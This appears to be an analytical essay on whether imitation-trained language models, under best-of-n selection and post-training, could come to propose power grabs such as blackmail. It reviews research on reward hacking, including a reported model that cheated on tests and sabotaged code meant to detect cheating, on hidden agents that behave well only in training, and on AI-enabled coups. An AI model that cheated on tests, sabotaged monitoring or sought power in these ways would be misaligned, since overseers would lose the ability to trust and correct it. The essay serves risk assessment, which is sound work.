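- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choices about what to think about. Whatever makes those choices has a goal and might seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation, so the simplest model it can have of their effects does not include the outside world.
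- In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They answer that human planning is far from ruthless optimisation, and that computing a plan inside a program does not carry it out.
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert a well-timed error. Cohen and Hutter think a hypothesis without the beings would explain the same data more simply.
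- The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own output as a story about an AI takeover. They reply that the human author it imitates does not know how to take over the world, so the story would contain no working plan.
- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a hidden agent that behaves well in training and pursues its own goal afterwards. In an imitator, such an agent would have nothing to do during training except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant could do that equally well, so training should wear the agent away. Cohen and Hutter admit that this is not a knockdown argument and that it depends on the network's design.

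David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made the sixth argument, which is close to the theorem about unprecedented events. He argued that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn to act optimally. Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator's hypothesis has to explain all its data, and that "people act like people, except in a few special contexts, where they act optimally" is an oddly complicated hypothesis.

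The theorem's proof uses cumbersome hypotheses of this kind, and requires only that they have nonzero weight and that something searches for them. If such a hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-30}$, the imitator's plans will follow it about once in a billion draws, as Cohen and Hutter would expect, but an agent with a budget of 21 nats can follow it every time.

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term, which they do consider dangerous. A company that draws plans from an imitator, ranks them by forecast and carries out the best one falls somewhere between the two. Where it falls depends on how many plans it draws and how much weight its model gives to plans that people would not follow. A developer can choose the number of plans, but the weight is much harder to measure, because even the human rate is unknown for a plan that people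 write less than once in a billion texts.

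## How far does post-training move a model away from human text?

Companies usually train a base model further before deploying it, using example replies, people's ratings, and tasks that a program can check. The ferry company would sample its plans from this post-trained model, so the $p$ in the ceiling $np$ is the probability that the post-trained model proposes a power grab, given the company's request. The rates of power grabs in human text and in the base model matter only as far as they affect $p$.

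### How density ratios multiply

Let $h(y)$ be the probability of a plan in human text, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the post-trained model, and $\pi_n(y)$ its probability after best-of-n. Then

$$\frac{\pi_n(y)}{h(y)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{h(y)}$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling can make a plan at most $n$ times likelier, but this doesn't limit how much likelier training can make it. If training made the blackmail plan 1,000 times likelier than it is in human text, best-of-100 could make it up to 100,000 times likelier. If the plan's rate in human text is one in a million, training raises it to one in 1,000, and 100 samples then include it 9.5% of the time. A reviewer who used the human rate and ignored training would calculate a maximum of 0.01%.

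The second factor can also be below 1, meaning that training made the plan rarer. If training made it 1,000 times rarer, best-of-100 would produce it at no more than a tenth of its human rate. The company would have to draw at least 1,000 plans for the plan to reach its human rate again.

A developer who only wants to limit the risk can estimate $\pi$ for the model in use, with forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, without knowing the human rate. But every round of training changes $\pi$, so an estimate for one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next.

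### Training with a penalty for straying

Developers who train on ratings often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $a$ is the base model, $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training looks for the distribution $Q$ that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $a$. The solution is the same exponential reweighting that soft best-of-n approaches by sampling:

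$$Q(y) \;=\; \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so ideal post-training makes any output at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before. With $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000. There is no such limit if rewards are unbounded above.

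Many tasks have only two rewards, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal result of training approaches the base model conditioned on success. Each successful output then becomes $1/A$ times as likely, where $A$ is the base model's success rate. Conditioning on success also produced the 91% power grabs in the example of the ferry company that wanted to be the world's only operator within a year. There, one plan in a million was blackmail, which always worked, while ordinary plans worked once in ten million tries.

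| Penalty strength $\beta$ | How many times likelier a successful plan becomes | Share of plans that are power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 21,500 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 580,000 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 907,000 | 91% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the model mostly harmless, but halving it again to 0.05 makes it propose blackmail nine times in ten. The danger again comes from how hard the goal is. If one in ten ordinary plans succeeds, training can make a successful plan at most ten times as likely, however weak the penalty is, so the probability of blackmail stays at or below one in 100,000.

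### Training on success alone

Recent reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often drops the penalty, so the objective no longer refers to the base model. Dymetman points out that every distribution that always succeeds gets the same top reward, whether it keeps the base model's mix of right answers or repeats a single one. For the easy ferry goal, a model that always proposed blackmail would therefore score as well as one that offered a range of good timetables, even though blackmail would be a million times more likely than before.

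Training is unlikely to end there in practice, because it reinforces the successes it samples, and only one in 100,000 of those would be blackmail at the start. The human-like prior still influences the result by determining which outputs training samples. But it doesn't set a hard limit, because a plan that happens to be sampled and reinforced early becomes more likely to appear again.

A weak penalty doesn't reliably solve this either, because a real network can usually only approximate the ideal distribution. Dymetman gives a toy case with five outputs, three of them correct. One candidate distribution is correct 93% of the time and closely matches the base model's mix of correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. The second scores better on the penalised objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. An output that receives such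 concentrated probability can have a density ratio far higher than $1/A$.

The experimental evidence for relying on penalties is also mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. It cites Gao and colleagues, who found that a penalty increased proxy reward at the same divergence but did not increase true reward.

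### Small changes per token, large changes per text

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On the trained models' answers to hard competition problems, the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions for a method without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for a more conservative method. Training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already plausible under the base model, though the method without a penalty could also reverse the base model's confident predictions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, changed far more positions.

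Changing a few tokens can still redirect the whole text. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a small base model wrote answers to 120 competition problems, and the trained model's preferred token was substituted only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The first substitution was always the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to open with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain.

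These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices. If training had doubled the probability of each of those choices, the exact text would have become $2^{250}$ times likelier, while the chance of a correct answer rose by a factor of less than two. Both can happen because a correct answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, and training moves probability among those wordings. A developer worried about blackmail needs a number like the chance of a correct answer, namely the total probability of all plans that amount to blackmail. Similar token probabilities do little to bound that total. In the 20-step blackmail path, doubling the probability of each step from one half to one made the whole path certain.

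### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets a model produce anything its base model could not, or only makes some of the base model's possible outputs more likely. The second possibility sounds reassuring to anyone who trusts the human-like prior.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring coverage, as Brown and colleagues had. Across mathematics, programming and visual problems, trained models did better with one sample per problem, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 samples. In another test, the base model solved nearly every problem that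 the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since a model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 very hard but solvable grade-school problems, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two competition problems and measured how predictable each token was under the base model. By this measure, the trained model's answers resembled the base model's most predictable ones. The sample is small, and a per-token average is a poor guide to the probability of a whole answer.

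Small changes in probability can be enough to correct a model's answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong when it took the most likely token at each step, but got right after reinforcement learning. Single samples from the base model were already right 23.5% of the time, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 samples. So training can have raised the average chance of a right answer by at most a factor of about four.

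If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening it without training should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled each text $y$ with probability proportional to $a(y)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is above 1, without using a scorer. They reported single-answer accuracy on a par with reinforcement learning, but their method repeatedly resamples parts of each answer. Several groups made the method more efficient in 2026. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speedups of 7 to 40 times, and Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, resample only near the uncertain tokens, where the sharpened distribution mainly departs from the base model.

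*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the sharpened probabilities by looking ahead from a few candidate tokens. With $\alpha$ = 4, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 70.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% with ordinary sampling and 74.0% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On programming problems, it solved 75.6% with sharpening and 56.1% after the same training.

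Zhang and colleagues found that, on their harder competition problems, the older resampling method gave no consistent gain over always taking the most likely token, while reinforcement learning nearly doubled accuracy. They conclude that the trained model makes some choices that sharpening doesn't reproduce, at least with that sampler and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

Sharpening usually makes rare plans rarer, whereas selecting with a scorer that rates them highly makes them more common. If one text is a million times rarer than another, raising the probabilities to the fourth power ($\alpha$ = 4) makes it $10^{24}$ times rarer. But the power applies to single texts, not to kinds of plan, so a rare kind of plan can become common. Suppose a model proposes blackmail 1% of the time, always in the same words, and spreads the other 99% evenly over a thousand ordinary plans. Each ordinary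 plan then has a probability of about 0.1%, and with $\alpha$ = 4 the model proposes blackmail 91% of the time. The example is extreme, because real blackmail plans vary in wording too. Ji and colleagues warn that their method could sharpen hazardous behaviour as well as reasoning, and recommend using it only on models that have had safety training or filtering.

### Evidence that longer training reaches further

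Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier work had stopped training too soon. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, summarise the claim as saying that prolonged training finds new regions of the solution space. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which builds on the approach for science and engineering questions, reports that performance kept improving over thousands of training steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues, who include several of the *ProRL* researchers, later reported in *BroRL* (2025) that a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 sampled answers per problem, and started improving again with 512.

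Yao and colleagues propose that both camps are right, but about different stages of training. In their analysis, the expected change to a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, so options that are rarely sampled hardly move at first. Training reinforces the good options that the model already samples often, and can make the rest even rarer. Once the probability of those good options nears 1, a better but rarer option can start to gain probability when it is occasionally sampled. They derive this for a single choice and illustrate it with a toy example, so their analysis doesn't establish when a large model would enter the second stage.

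Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples, mostly early on, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the falling total hid the gains. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, single-sample accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples (the share of problems solved at least once) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's.

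The base model may still be able to solve a problem that it fails in all 256 samples, though. If its success rate is 0.1%, it has a 77% chance of failing every time. Language models almost never give a text zero probability, so the disagreement about "new" abilities is partly about how large a density ratio has to be for an ability to count as new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests when the ratio is large. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning went beyond the base model only on tasks that pre-training had covered thinly, and only when the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

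Post-training could make a rare plan common whether it only sharpens the base model's distribution or adds new behavior. Suppose training turned a one-in-a-million blackmail plan into the model's usual proposal. Researchers could fairly call this sharpening, because the base model could already produce the plan, even though its probability would have risen roughly a millionfold. The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is compatible with any increase in a plan's probability, up to certainty.

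How much training raises the probability of a rare plan depends partly on whether the model ever samples that plan during training. Chen and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers per problem in each of 20 passes, or about 1.2 million answers in all. If the plan's probability stayed constant, a run of that size on business plans would sample a one-in-a-million plan about once, or about 77 times with 512 answers per problem. But each rewarded occurrence makes the plan slightly more likely, so when training uses an outcome scorer, these increases can compound as they do in repeated refinement.

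### Extreme behaviour after training

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, makes harmful replies much less likely but does not eliminate them, as Angell and colleagues showed by repeatedly sampling safety-trained models. Suppose a model complies with some request half the time before refusal training and once in 10,000 times afterwards, a 5,000-fold reduction. Best-of-5,000 sampling with a scorer that prefers compliance would bring the compliance rate back up to 39%.

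Character training teaches a model general traits instead of a list of requests to refuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described its version in *Claude's Character* (2024). The model writes several replies and ranks them by how well they fit a list of traits, and Anthropic trains on the rankings. In the reweighting formula, the reward is how well a reply fits the traits. If blackmail gets a reward of 0, ordinary plans get 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal result makes blackmail about 22,000 times rarer. This holds only for the kinds of request that the training covers, and only if the rankings place blackmail below ordinary plans.

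Training can also increase extreme behaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a test program early so that the test reported success. It also began doing other harmful things, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

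One possible explanation is that training works like updating a prior. Suppose that 0.1% of the people who wrote a model's training text cheat and would also sabotage their colleagues' work, and that these people are 1,000 times likelier than the rest to write a cheating solution. Rewarding cheating then raises their weight from 0.1% to 50%, which makes sabotage 500 times likelier even in situations where the model was never rewarded for cheating. The numbers are invented, but one of Anthropic's remedies fits this explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared, as we would expect if cheating with permission is weaker evidence of a malicious author.

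After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better. For the ferry company, a low rate of bad replies in conversation is therefore weak evidence about how a system will behave when it writes and carries out long plans.

Limiting the number of samples offers little protection once training has made a harmful behaviour common. Suppose an agent attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 30% of runs. Ten independent runs would then include at least one such attack 97% of the time. Even at a rate of 6%, the figure would be 46%.

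## How many different plans are there in n samples?

A company that draws 100 replies from a post-trained model may get far fewer than 100 different plans. If every reply proposes cheaper fares and a better timetable, best-of-100 only chooses among wordings of one plan. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent, different samples that would explore as much as the $n$ samples drawn, is then close to 1.

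### Counting plans instead of texts

To estimate it, a developer first sorts the samples into groups, so that each group holds one plan in different words. A person, a trained classifier or another language model can do the sorting. The simplest estimate is the number of groups. But suppose 91 of the 100 replies propose cheaper fares and nine others each propose something different. The count is 10, although nearly every draw gives the same plan. A second estimate takes the share $f_i$ of samples in each group and computes the exponential of the entropy:

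$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i f_i \log f_i\Big)$$

If $k$ groups are equally common, this equals $k$. For the 100 replies it is 1.65.

The count is the better guide to best-of-n with a good scorer, which can pick a plan that occurs only once. The entropy is the better guide to what someone sees in a handful of draws. Neither gives the probability of a plan that has not turned up yet, so a rare kind of plan needs its own calculation. The number of samples that gives an even chance of drawing a plan of probability $p$ is

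$$n = \frac{\log 2}{-\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

If the base model proposes a certain kind of plan once in 1,000 samples, you need about 700 samples for an even chance of getting one. If post-training cuts the rate to one in a million, you need about 700,000. With 700 samples, the post-trained model then has only a 0.07% chance of producing such a plan, which is less than the base model's 0.1% chance with a single sample.

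Training can cause such a cut even if no one targets the plan. Suppose each kind of plan has one wording, the most likely one has a probability of 90%, and the rare one has 0.1%. If training then squares all the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the rare plan's probability falls to about 1 in 800,000.

Measures of vocabulary miss this, because a model can vary its words while repeating its idea. "Run fewer stops" and "cut journey times by serving only the main harbours" share hardly any words but describe the same plan. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared a base model with a post-trained version on story prompts. A score for distinct short word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between replies fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

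### What the measurements show

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model of people's preferences. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The summaries varied much less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which checks whether summaries contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. They also found no clear effect on variety in instruction-following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

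*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) groups replies more directly, treating two as equivalent unless a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on them. For each of 1,100 open-ended prompts, they drew ten replies from each of 20 models. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct replies out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five replies that the paper prints, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars.

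Within a model family, larger models usually gave less varied replies. Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74 distinct replies and Llama-3.1-405B gave 3.20, but much of the small model's variety came from poor replies. On a ten-point scale that rewards replies for being both new and good, the small model scored 2.81 and the large one scored 3.39.

The lowest counts are hard to interpret because the classifier agreed with people on only 79% of held-out pairs (an appendix gives 71%). If it wrongly separated equivalent replies a fifth of the time, independently for each comparison, ten copies of one idea would count as about two distinct replies. A score of 1.76 could therefore come from replies with no variety.

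A human-like prior could resemble either one person or a population. One person asked ten times for the best car would probably name the same one each time, and answers vary only between people. A post-trained model that always recommends the same Toyota is therefore like one person, while a base model approximates a population.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition within and across models. They drew 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from 25 models, and compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity among one model's replies to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

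Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities overstate the repetition. Replies on unrelated topics have a similarity of about 0.11, but replies that express different ideas in answer to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. But the similarity between different models is barely higher than different ideas would produce, at least at the lower end of its range.

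Grouping replies by idea gives firmer evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Across all replies, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but 132 replies offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share was 85.1%. The study has no human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so an accurate imitation of people may produce similar results.

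Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed measurement by training stage. They drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model with published checkpoints and training data. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage added or removed, averaged over the tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
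|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7% | 93% |

The effective number of replies, another entropy-based measure, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of 16. The drop is more informative than the values themselves because this measure uses graded similarity between replies instead of sorting them into groups. Even 16 replies with 16 different ideas would score only about 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7.

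Part of the lost variety is wrong answers that the model no longer gives, which is an improvement. On grade-school mathematics, the base model is right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by measuring variety among correct replies alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

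### Why post-training narrows the plans

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame a preference for the familiar among the people who rate replies. They took 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness and found that people rated the more predictable reply as more helpful, with predictability measured by a base model. Their model of the reward is the true quality $r$ plus $\alpha$ times the log probability of the text under the base model $a$. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then gives

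$$Q(y) \;\propto\; a(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When many replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and the first gives more weight to those that were already common. With $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, which is the squaring in the earlier example.

The ratings support the direction of this effect better than its size. The fit gave $\alpha$ values of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, but it used the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the text. For a 300-token reply and $\beta$ = 0.05, a value that Kirk and colleagues used, the exponent would be about 1.04, far too small to turn one in 1,000 into one in a million. The two studies may also scale their rewards differently. The formula also predicts that a stronger KL penalty should restore variety, but variety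 fell further when Kirk and colleagues tried this.

Preference ratings also can't explain the diversity lost before preference training. On a poem task, Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured a diversity score of 45.4% for a 70-billion-parameter base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

Narrow example replies are a likely cause of that part. The Olmo Think model trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct model started from the collapsed Think checkpoint, trained on examples from a wider mix of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. The two models differ in more than the breadth of their data, so the comparison suggests this cause but doesn't prove it.

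Other work points to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, the answers to 40 to 79% of the questions in one test all had the same meaning. The paper also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Which training stage reduces variety probably depends on which stage's data are narrow.

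### Getting the variety back

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, making unlikely tokens more common. If training had only squared the token probabilities, $T = 2$ would undo it exactly. High temperatures tend to produce incoherent text, so developers usually add a filter. Jiang and colleagues used $T = 2$ with a min-p filter set to drop every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Extreme repetition declined, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

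Such filters also cut off the tail of the distribution. If a wording of the blackmail plan needs a token that the filter always drops, no number of samples will produce that wording.

Rewording the request helps only a little. *NoveltyBench* found small gains from paraphrasing the prompt or instructing the model to give unique answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested five rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. Among the replies that a labeller could classify, the best rewordings cut the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and nobody checked the quality of the replies.

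Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better. In *NoveltyBench*, this brought three leading models to roughly the variety of the eight human writers, and two of them beat the writers on the combined measure of novelty and quality. But it also makes rare plans more likely to appear. If the plans already listed cover 99.9% of the model's probability, and the model draws its next plan from the rest in proportion to their original probabilities, an unlisted one-in-a-million plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next. As with rewrites of a surviving plan, a rate measured on the original request no longer limits the risk.

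Verbalized sampling asks the model for several replies at once, with a probability for each. On the poem task, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with this method and 23.8% with an ordinary request. The standard version lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Versions that add reasoning or several turns raised quality for larger models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

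Much of the gain from verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, although it had a clearer advantage on stories and poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked to give probabilities and 93% when not.

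Verbalized sampling works because the model retains the wider distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models usually predicted the spread of people's answers more accurately when they stated it in words than when researchers estimated it from repeated samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this gap to post-training. A plan that no longer appears in ordinary samples may therefore return when someone asks for unusual plans. One version of the standard prompt requests only replies with a probability below 10%.

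Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the collapse at inference time alone. The only such remedy they tested, switching off the model's reasoning, lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and did not restore variety. They did not test prompts that ask for alternatives, so their result is not evidence against them.

Sampling from the base model restores the variety that post-training removed, but lowers quality. On story prompts, the Olmo base model had an effective number of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained models, but a language model judge preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. A good scorer can make up for the lower quality on tasks with checkable answers. On grade-school mathematics, every version of Olmo 3, including the base model, found a right answer within 16 samples for 94 to 97% of the problems.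 This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up when given many attempts. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that best-of-16 from the fine-tuned model beat the RLHF model on summaries, although it lost on instruction-following.

Developers can also preserve variety during training. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned some copies of Olmo 3 on more varied examples than others, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. On task families left out of the fine-tuning, the model trained on more varied examples solved 16.9 percentage points more problems with eight attempts at each, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. So developers have a commercial reason to widen the distribution they sample from. AlphaGo's search similarly worked better with the varied moves of a network that imitated people.

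### When an extreme plan is among the few that remain

Narrow sampling makes the ferry company less likely to pick plans from the tail, but this protects it only from plans that training has made rarer. If training has made blackmail the most common plan, even the lawyer who ranks it last has little else to choose from. If 97% of the model's plans are blackmail, a batch of ten contains nothing else 74% of the time, which falls to 5% for a batch of 100. At 99.9%, a batch of 100 contains nothing else 90% of the time, and the lawyer could then avoid blackmail only with the power to reject the whole batch.

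Many companies using the same model face this risk together. Suppose 1,000 ferry companies each ask one model for a plan. If the model draws from a varied distribution and proposes blackmail with probability one in 1,000 per reply, on average one company gets a blackmail plan, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. Now suppose that post-training has fixed the model on a single plan, with a one in 1,000 chance that this plan is blackmail. The expected number of companies that get a blackmail plan is still one, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that all of them do.

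Asking a second company's model helps only if the two models differ. The river metaphor dominated replies across 15 models from three companies, which suggests they may differ little on some requests. None of these studies looked specifically at long strategic plans, where models may differ more.

When a model's plans vary little, its usual behaviour is easier to test. If it proposes blackmail 97% of the time in some context, a single sample there will almost certainly reveal it. But the tester has to try that context. Karouzos and colleagues found that the loss of variety differs greatly between tasks, so a model that gives varied plans for timetables may give only one for harbour boards.

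## Do the tails of human text contain a workable power grab?

Selecting for success makes power grabs common only if they succeed more often than ordinary plans, so it matters whether people have written down any that would work. This question combines four claims:

1. Human text describes power grabs.
2. A model trained on that text can produce a plan for one.
3. The plan would work for whoever carries it out.
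4. A scorer could recognise that it would work.

Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose the company's model proposes a power grab once in a million samples, and one in 1,000 of those would work on this particular coast. A million samples then have a 63% chance of including a power grab, but only a 0.1% chance of including a workable one. If the scorer approves every workable power grab and mistakenly approves 1% of the unworkable ones, only about 9% of those it approves would work. A power grab that fails can still ruin the people it targets.

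### What people have written down

Human text does describe power grabs. In 1968 the strategist Edward Luttwak published a handbook that explained step by step how to overthrow a government. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) recalls that many reviewers thought the handbook's practical detail would have been better left unwritten. A revised edition, *Coup d'État*, appeared in 2016.

Such plans have also often succeeded. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempted coups in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. They count an attempt if members of the military or other elites within the state apparatus tried illegally and openly to unseat the chief executive, and call it successful if the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts from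 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54%. Coups are rare, but not extremely so. The working paper *Coups and regimes* reports 491 coups since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years.

Human text also includes many fictional stories in which machines take over the world. These stories make a model more likely to write such a plan, especially when the text casts the planner as an AI. They provide much less evidence about whether the plan would work, since a novelist can make any plan succeed.

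A workable plan also doesn't have to appear whole in the training text. If books describe ten ways to gain influence over a board, ten ways to pay for it and ten ways to keep it quiet, those 30 parts can be combined into 1,000 plans. Some of these may suit a situation that no author had in mind. AlphaEvolve did well on mathematical problems that could be solved by combining known parts.

AI may also make old plans work better. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human helpers, who can refuse, defect or talk. Suppose a plan needs 20 helpers, each with an independent 95% chance of staying loyal. All 20 stay loyal only 36% of the time. If software does their work reliably, the plan loses this weakness, and its historical failure rate overstates its chance of failing.

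### Why a success rate of one half says little about a sampled plan

The people in these records started with advantages that a ferry company lacks. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by people inside the state, so their 49.7% does not cover outsiders. Even among insiders, Albrecht and colleagues found that coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 were much more likely to succeed when they came from the top of the military than from its lower and middle ranks. An accurate description of a general's plan is therefore of little use to someone who is not a general.

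The plotters also chose when to act. In Capozza's model in *When Coups Win*, plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate near one half reflects how much risk they accept, not how easy governments are to overthrow. A language model instead samples its plans from a distribution, and most of them would be plans that a careful plotter would have dropped.

The Cline Center's register also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting these as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. Quietly abandoned plots seldom leave any record. If there were ten of them for every coup launched, and half of the launched coups succeeded, fewer than 5% of all the plans would have led to power.

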